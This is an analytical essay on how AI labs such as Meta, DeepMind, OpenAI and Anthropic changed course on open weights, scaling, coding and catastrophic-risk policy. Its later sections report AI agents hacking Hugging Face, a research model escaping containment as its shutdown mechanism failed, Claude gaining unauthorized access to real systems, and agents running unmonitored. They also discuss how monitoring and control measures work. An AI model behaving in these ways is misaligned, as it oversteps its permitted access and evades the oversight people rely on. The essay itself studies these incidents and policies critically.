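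Some of the new evidence did favor openness. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model, saying that closed models had too many restrictions on cybersecurity work. But Zuckerberg had promised open models in April, before the hack. Meta also had an opening in the market, because Chinese companies were leading in open-weight models and businesses were worried about the cost of closed ones. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that his essay also defended distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation benefits a lab that is behind more than it benefits the leader.

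The commercial explanations also have a weakness. In 2024, commentators said that Meta was open because it was behind, and in 2026 they said that it had closed Muse Spark because it was behind. Meta was still behind in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that its updated model trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding test, and a month later it was open again. If being behind can explain either policy, it doesn't explain why Meta chose one over the other. A better commercial explanation would have to specify in advance which kinds of pressure lead a company to open its models.

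### A letter about open weights

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, although all three companies depend on closed models.

Signing the letter did not require Google or OpenAI to release anything, so it is weak evidence of what they believe. Anthropic's refusal to sign made the company unpopular with developers and policymakers, but it also suited its business. Amodei wrote that he had never called for a ban on open models and that less capable ones were "a public good", so his disagreement with the other labs may be smaller than the dispute over the letter suggests.

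### Did games make DeepMind late?

DeepMind became famous for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The common account is that this success committed the lab to games and reinforcement learning, so it was slow to see the promise of large language models, which are first trained to predict text.

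The dates partly support this account. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. A year later, *Reward is enough*, a paper by four researchers with ties to DeepMind, argued that maximizing reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. DeepMind did not present a language model of comparable size until Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3.

However, DeepMind must have started work on Gopher well before publishing it, because a model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, takes time to build and test. DeepMind also can't still have been dismissing language models, because three months after Gopher it used a smaller model, Chinchilla, to show that labs had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

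Other labs provide a better test of whether DeepMind's attachment to games caused its delay. If it did, labs without that attachment should have responded sooner. *Is OpenAI OK?* says that OpenAI bet on scaling with far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Meta's research lab, and that nearly everyone else ignored the evidence until well after GPT-3. This is one commentator's judgment, and it is too harsh on Google Brain, whose researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind models like GPT-3, in 2017. But it suggests that many labs were slow to scale up. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early study of scaling, but Baidu did not take the lead.

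OpenAI fits the common account even less well. It also worked on games, and in April 2019, two months after it announced GPT-2, its program beat the world champions at Dota 2, a complicated team video game. Its commitment to reinforcement learning did not stop it from working on language models, though that commitment may have been weaker than DeepMind's.

Google had no product to compete with ChatGPT when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and this is often what people mean when they call DeepMind late. Google already had several large language models, but it had to decide whether to release an unreliable chatbot and whether to risk its profitable search business. DeepMind and Google Brain were also separate organizations until April 2023. These facts explain the missing product better than an attachment to Go does. DeepMind's old belief may have delayed its research by some months, but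 nobody has shown how many.

### From larger models to reasoning models

The belief behind GPT-3 was that language models would keep improving as labs used more computing power, more text and larger models. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, put numbers on this. In their estimate, a model's prediction error was roughly proportional to

C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computing power used well in training. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Halving the error would take about a million times as much. A small fall in error can bring a large gain in ability, but even if the formula held perfectly, each further improvement would become extremely expensive.

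It is therefore hard to say what would have counted against the belief. Critics who said in 2024 that scaling had "hit a wall" often meant that the latest gains were disappointing for the money spent, which is consistent with the formula. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, was more specific that December. He said that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its current form because computing power was growing but the supply of internet text was not.

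OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, three months earlier. It had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The company was looking for another way to improve its models before outsiders agreed that it needed one. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, its researchers published a related study in which they trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution.

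OpenAI also continued to rely on pre-training. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, then its largest pre-trained model. Its open-weight models of August 2025 were also pre-trained, then went through what OpenAI calls a "high-compute" stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had added a second approach while keeping the first, which is much easier than admitting that the first was wrong.

Competition does not explain this change very well, because OpenAI was already ahead of its rivals when it released a reasoning model before they did. It could have been protecting its lead, or it could have had private evidence that larger pre-training runs were becoming poor value. Either way, the case counts against the idea that a successful lab repeats its old method until a rival overtakes it. *Is OpenAI OK?* had warned in 2024 that OpenAI could go on scaling successfully for years and then miss the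 next big idea. OpenAI did not miss reasoning models, although some of the people who had worked on them had left.

### OpenAI drops side projects for coding

OpenAI seems to have been slower to focus on coding. Celia (2026) writes in *Deconstructing Anthropic* that it "only woke up" to the importance of coding in March 2026, when it cut side projects such as its video generator Sora and made coding its top priority. This is the English version of the Chinese newsletter article on the two companies' cultures, so it has the same problem of hindsight. Its account of the decision is also secondhand.

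By then the evidence was well over a year old. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done well with programmers after its release in June 2024, 21 months before the reported decision. But OpenAI almost certainly knew about coding already, since one of its models powered GitHub Copilot, a popular programming assistant, in 2021. The reported change in 2026 was in how much of the company worked on it.

Competition is an obvious explanation. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $45 billion in the first months of 2026, by Celia's figures, and any rival would have wanted a share of that, whatever it believed about coding and the future of AI. But the belief in question was largely about what would be useful and profitable, so the revenue was also evidence about it. That makes it almost impossible to tell whether rivals changed course because they had learned something or because they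 wanted the revenue.

Celia blames OpenAI's delay on too many projects and on leaders who found it hard to say no. If that is right, OpenAI explored plenty of ideas but was slow to exploit the best one, which is the opposite of the problem strong-culture firms are supposed to have.

The Chinese text, as published by 虎嗅网, adds that good coding models depend on tedious engineering, such as cleaning data, that rarely makes anyone famous. It says that OpenAI's best researchers preferred original work, while Anthropic could get hundreds of people to do this work because they cared more about the mission than about personal credit. It also says that OpenAI could still catch up because it was better at competition-level programming problems and had more computing power. If this explanation is correct, culture affects both how soon a lab adopts a new plan and how well the lab carries it out.

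### Anthropic's bet on scaling and code

Anthropic is the main example of a lab that gained by refusing to change. It was unusually confident in scaling, understandably, since four of its founders were core authors of the scaling research. Celia says that Anthropic kept investing in pre-training and data while well-known researchers elsewhere said progress had stalled.

Anthropic's commitment to coding wavered early on. In 2021, when the company was struggling to raise money and needed a business that could pay for itself, a founder wrote an internal document on why it should focus on coding. The plan was that customers would use a coding model for real work, and the resulting data would help train a better one. When fundraising became easier, the company dropped the idea in favor of a more general model. It returned to coding only after ChatGPT had captured the consumer market. Starting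 with the training of Claude 3, it gradually increased its investment as customers responded well.

Celia calls this half foresight and half luck. It is also a fairly good example of updating, because Anthropic changed its plan when its circumstances changed, tried coding on a moderate scale, and committed further as results came in. Every step suited its commercial interest, so this is again weak evidence that the company would respond as well to something it did not want to hear.

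Anthropic also had less choice than its rivals. It had raised only about a third as much money as OpenAI and could not have paid for 300 projects, so what looks like conviction may partly have been the result of a tight budget.

Celia's picture of a lab that ignored every fashion is somewhat exaggerated. From March 2024, Anthropic's models could interpret images, and in February 2025 it released one that could reason at length before answering. It adopted this new method within five months of o1's release, while keeping its belief in scale.

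When a lab keeps a belief that turns out to be right, outsiders learn very little about how it treats evidence. Suppose that a stubborn lab has a 95% chance of keeping a true belief through a few years of mixed results, and a lab that weighs evidence carefully has an 80% chance, because misleading results sometimes lead it to drop the belief. An outsider who thought the two kinds of lab equally likely, and then saw a lab keep the belief, should put the chance that it was stubborn at 54%. The two kinds of lab would behave very differently only if the belief were false.

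In 2024, Amodei described his approach modestly. He said that he had seen consensus overturned overnight several times and had learned to concentrate on his own bets, and that being right half the time would still be valuable because he would be offering something others did not. This makes sense in an industry with several labs, which benefits when they bet on different things. It is more dangerous when applied to a lab's beliefs about safety, because other people would suffer the consequences when the lab was wrong.

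### How long the changes took

The table gives the lag in calendar months for the cases in which it is possible to date both the evidence and the change.

| Case | Evidence | Change | Lag | Main rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI releases weights again | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | August 2025 | 7 months | Competition and customer demand |
| Meta closes its newest model | Llama 4's reception, April 2025 | April 2026 | 12 months | New team, protecting its technology |
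| DeepMind presents a very large language model | GPT-3, May 2020 | December 2021 | 19 months | Time needed to build it |
| OpenAI turns to reasoning models | Sutskever's argument, December 2024 | September 2024 | −3 months | Private evidence, protecting its lead |
| OpenAI puts coding first | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | March 2026 | 21 months | Anthropic's revenue |

These figures depend heavily on the starting date, which can make either lab look slow or quick. If the count starts in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, a capable open-weight model, OpenAI took 25 months to release weights again instead of seven. If it starts with GPT-2, DeepMind took 34 months instead of 19.

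The lags in the table are all two years or less, much shorter than Polaroid's. But an AI lab can fall a generation of models behind in less than two years.

Five changes at three companies are enough to show that labs with firm public beliefs can change course, but not whether strong cultures slowed or sped up those changes. These cases, like those of Polaroid and Intel, are well known because of how they ended.

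It is also unclear whether the lags measure culture, since each may reflect one executive's views more than what thousands of people share. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and could open or close its models whatever his employees believed. Altman announced his change of mind while some of his colleagues still disagreed.

A proper comparison would include companies with the same information but no strong belief at stake. For example, a cloud company that rents out other people's models has little reason to care whether they are open or closed. If such companies had started offering open-weight models long before OpenAI released its own, conviction might partly explain OpenAI's delay. If they had moved at about the same time, the market would probably explain more of it.

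## AI labs' record of changing course on risk

A lab that misjudges how dangerous its models are may see nothing wrong for years, whereas its sales would show if it had misjudged its customers. To assess the danger, it has to rely on tests, small incidents and argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote down in advance what they would do as their models became more dangerous, so outsiders can compare those plans with what the companies did.

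### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy required matching safeguards. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

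This kind of rule can work like Intel's rule about factory capacity, because people can act on it before anyone has changed their mind. Anthropic's staff would have to add safeguards, or stop, before they all agreed that a model was dangerous. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the rules pushed it to build better safeguards. It introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, and says it took such precautions when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

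Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third version ended that general commitment in February 2026.

| Version | What Anthropic committed to |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
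| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay highly capable models in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a note that it may also pause in other situations |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, promises delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that case and its own precautions are worse than theirs. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless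 rival, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

### Why Anthropic changed the promise

The company had found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Intel's planners had an easier job because the margin on a wafer is easy to interpret.

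Anthropic's remaining reasons were that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules and that some of the safeguards required at later stages looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic weakened its commitment to stop even though its case for the models' safety had weakened. The company argues that the danger depends on what every lab does. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it says, the most careless labs would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet, so it gave up the commitment because of what it expects other labs to do.

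Anthropic writes that even in 2023 it expected the later requirements to be difficult or impossible to meet alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. The main thing it had learned by 2026 was that they were not. It is legitimate to revise a plan because a political forecast failed, but this revision also removed a constraint on the business.

Anthropic's old policy required whatever safeguards would keep risk at an acceptable level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw dropping this requirement as breaking a promise, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. In Anthropic's defense, the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might relax its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But some employees had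 told outsiders that the policy was binding, and a promise isn't binding if the company can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep.

### Thresholds that move

Anthropic made two smaller changes to its rules shortly before it had to follow them. One came in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, the month the company first had to meet its stricter security standard. This version removed sophisticated insiders, such as an employee capable of stealing a model, from the threats the standard covered. Anthropic reasoned that too few employees could do this to affect the risk much.

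The other change was to the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Suppose that progress stays at 10 units a year but would have slowed to 4 without AI tools. AI has made progress more than twice as fast as it would have been, but no faster than before. On July 8, 2026, Anthropic specified that a case like this would not cross the threshold, which it intends to capture the start of a runaway acceleration. Its next risk assessment described its models as of a week later.

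Both explanations are sensible, and people often discover that a definition is vague when they first have to apply it. The company also tightened some rules. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, demand outside reviews of its risk assessments. But a lab that wanted to keep building would make the same two changes and give the same reasons. To tell which motive was at work, an outsider would want to know whether revisions made close to a threshold usually loosen it, and two cases are too few to show a pattern.

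### Does a careful lab pull its rivals upward?

Anthropic's founding belief is that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and have to match its good practices to hire the same people. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

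Amodei admits a tension in the plan, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic can cite some evidence that others copied its approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within months. Some companies introduced filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began to require labs to publish safety frameworks. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an assessment by METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from the AI agents that the four companies used internally.

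But labs responding to the same pressure would also have adopted similar policies at about the same time. The British government, for example, had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic itself says one part of the plan mostly failed. It had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too ambiguous.

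Even clear evidence that other labs copy Anthropic's safeguards would not be enough to confirm the belief that the world is safer with the company than without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other labs would create a 10% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. Copying its safeguards cuts their risk by a fifth, to 8%, and Anthropic's own models add 1 percentage point, so the total is 9% and the company has made the world safer. Now suppose that competition from Anthropic also makes the other labs hurry, which raises their risk by a quarter, from 8% back to 10%. The total is then 11%, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic, even though the other labs copied its safeguards.

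Better evidence against the belief would therefore show that Anthropic speeds up the race, for example if rivals shortened their testing whenever it released a strong model. It would also count against Anthropic if rivals copied only its easier practices. The belief also implies that bad examples spread. If Anthropic's rules led other labs to raise their standards in 2023, then dropping its commitment to pause should have made it easier for them to do without one. Mowshowitz raises this problem when he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

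Critics also doubt that a company in Anthropic's position can judge the matter fairly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, condemned the company for racing toward AI that can improve itself.

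Karpf also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's call. OpenAI now wants international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. This looks like the upward pull Amodei describes, except that OpenAI had already had serious accidents of its own by then.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gives two reasons for changing how fast the company developed its models. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and early results suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability that OpenAI had defined in advance.

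OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also tightened the limits on what models could reach from its research systems and began to rewrite its safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources toward safety.

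According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model gained limited internet access on September 20 from an environment that was supposed to prevent it, and the mechanism for shutting the model down also failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI then announced in October that frontier models would have no internet access during training, as Campbell reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI has to make a safety case, an argument from evidence that the model is safe enough. Its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central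 system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI reacted quickly. The September pause began on the day of the incident, and the new shutdown system addresses what had failed. But the tighter controls announced in August had not prevented the September escape. A company can respond promptly to each accident and still be slow to reach the general conclusion, in this case that its models were harder to contain than it had thought.

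Any company would also find it hard to ignore an attack by its own AI on another company. Customers and governments would have demanded a response whatever OpenAI's staff believed, so the pause after the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence of how well the company learns. If OpenAI had paused training only because of the warning about Astra, that would have been good evidence that it acts on warnings, since nothing had gone wrong with that model yet, the results were preliminary, and the company had set the threshold beforehand. But the incident and the warning came within weeks of each other, and outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

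### An outside check on what Anthropic believes

Accidents led OpenAI to correct its view of its models. A lab with no such accident needs some other check, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the models the company had in July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

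Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them trustworthy. They judged the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

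Someone can agree that a risk is low while having little faith in the tests. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned before testing, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.3% if the tests would catch a dangerous model 95% of the time, but only to about 2.6% if they would catch it half the time. Both figures might count as low, but the second is still about half the original risk.

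METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe may have a successor that is strong enough, and the argument would then fail even if nobody had learned anything new about the model's goals. Anthropic also argues, in part, that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Past experience is real evidence, but the most successful students in the phone-company simulation relied on their past experience for too long.

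The same three researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. METR has since gained much better access. On October 15, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

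With more access, METR still agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

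Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has no power over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Its criticisms show that it doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's beliefs. But if people at both organizations learned to think about AI risk from the same colleagues, their agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence, as is agreement among colleagues in Van den Steen's model.

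METR's reviews seem to affect what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

### Amodei changes his mind about speed

In 2023, many people called on labs to pause their most powerful training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers.

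By September 2026 he had decided that labs should slow down, for two recent reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. By his own account, he responded to this evidence within a few months. Anthropic had seen less severe incidents itself, but he was partly learning from another company's accident, which is harder than learning from one's own.

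Anthropic's actions have been more modest than its warning. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

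Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous AI, so the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Anthropic calls the rule a small first step, and Amodei said that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Neither delay is large compared with the danger Amodei describes, but the six-week one is probably the better sign that he means what he says, because postponing a model costs revenue, while a company can keep selling its current models during the 14 days.

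### Facts, means and aims

Anthropic has changed some of its beliefs readily and others not at all, partly because evidence affects them in different ways. Beliefs about facts concern what the models or the world are like, and beliefs about means concern which actions will achieve what the company wants. An aim is something the company wants for its own sake.

| Belief | Kind | What evidence would bear on it | What Anthropic did |
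| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk from misalignment in its models is very low | Fact | Tests and incidents | Raised its rating to low, August 2026 |
| It should stop if its safeguards fall behind, whatever rivals do | Means | How rivals and governments would respond | Dropped, February 2026 |
| Building AI at the frontier makes the world safer | Means | How the industry would have behaved without Anthropic | Kept |
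| AI should bring great benefits without a catastrophe | Aim | None directly | Kept |

A lab can reasonably keep its aims when the evidence changes, since no test result can show that catastrophe is acceptable. Evidence can still reveal that two aims conflict. Amodei wants AI to bring its benefits soon, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. If a careful lab could not achieve both, he would have to choose, even though neither aim had been proved wrong.

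A strong culture could do the most damage in its beliefs about means, such as whether Anthropic should exist. Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it, so even an ideal reasoner would change their mind slowly on that question. Anthropic's employees also have strong reasons to want the answer to be yes, so slow change could reflect either careful reasoning or self-deception.

The belief is also hard to dislodge because it draws support from opposite results, so neither can test it. If Anthropic's models look safe, the company can go on building them, and if they look dangerous, the world seems to need a careful lab at the frontier even more. Amodei does write that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is hard to meet, because a lab could discover that all its current methods were inadequate and still think that better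 ones were possible.

### Explaining danger away or noticing it sooner

Some critics think that shared belief leads labs to explain away evidence against building. On this view, people who doubt that the work should continue leave or never join, and the rest learn to treat each new danger as a reason for their company to do more. The record partly supports this. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause before it ever had to act on that commitment. It has changed its rules, its ratings and its timetable, but each change has allowed it to go on building more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

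The opposing view is that a culture centered on risk makes people notice danger sooner, because they look for it and respect colleagues who find it. Anthropic had rules about biological weapons before any model could help much with them, and it raised its own risk rating without a catastrophe forcing it to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the company's risk reports, since Anthropic used them to disclose alarming facts it could have kept private, including that some of its agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

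How long problems went undetected is a better test of this view than what the company says, and the results are mixed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company also discovered that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months.

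People at Anthropic seem to investigate thoroughly once they suspect a problem, but to be less good at suspecting one. The company needed seven months and a request from outside to find the January incident. It then searched 481 million records and published the result, which a company that explained danger away would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI isn't a simple comparison for Anthropic. Anthropic has the more risk-centered reputation, but OpenAI made a large interruption to its training in August, before Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI also had the worse accident, so the pause may reflect how much evidence it faced. The published records also don't show how many small incidents at OpenAI went unnoticed, or for how long. Outsiders could compare the labs if both searched their records in the same way and reported when each incident happened and when someone first noticed it.

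Both views may be right, but about different beliefs. At Polaroid, one shared belief helped produce a digital camera and another kept it off the market. Anthropic's culture could similarly make its staff quick to find a dangerous model and slow to ask whether the company should be building such models.
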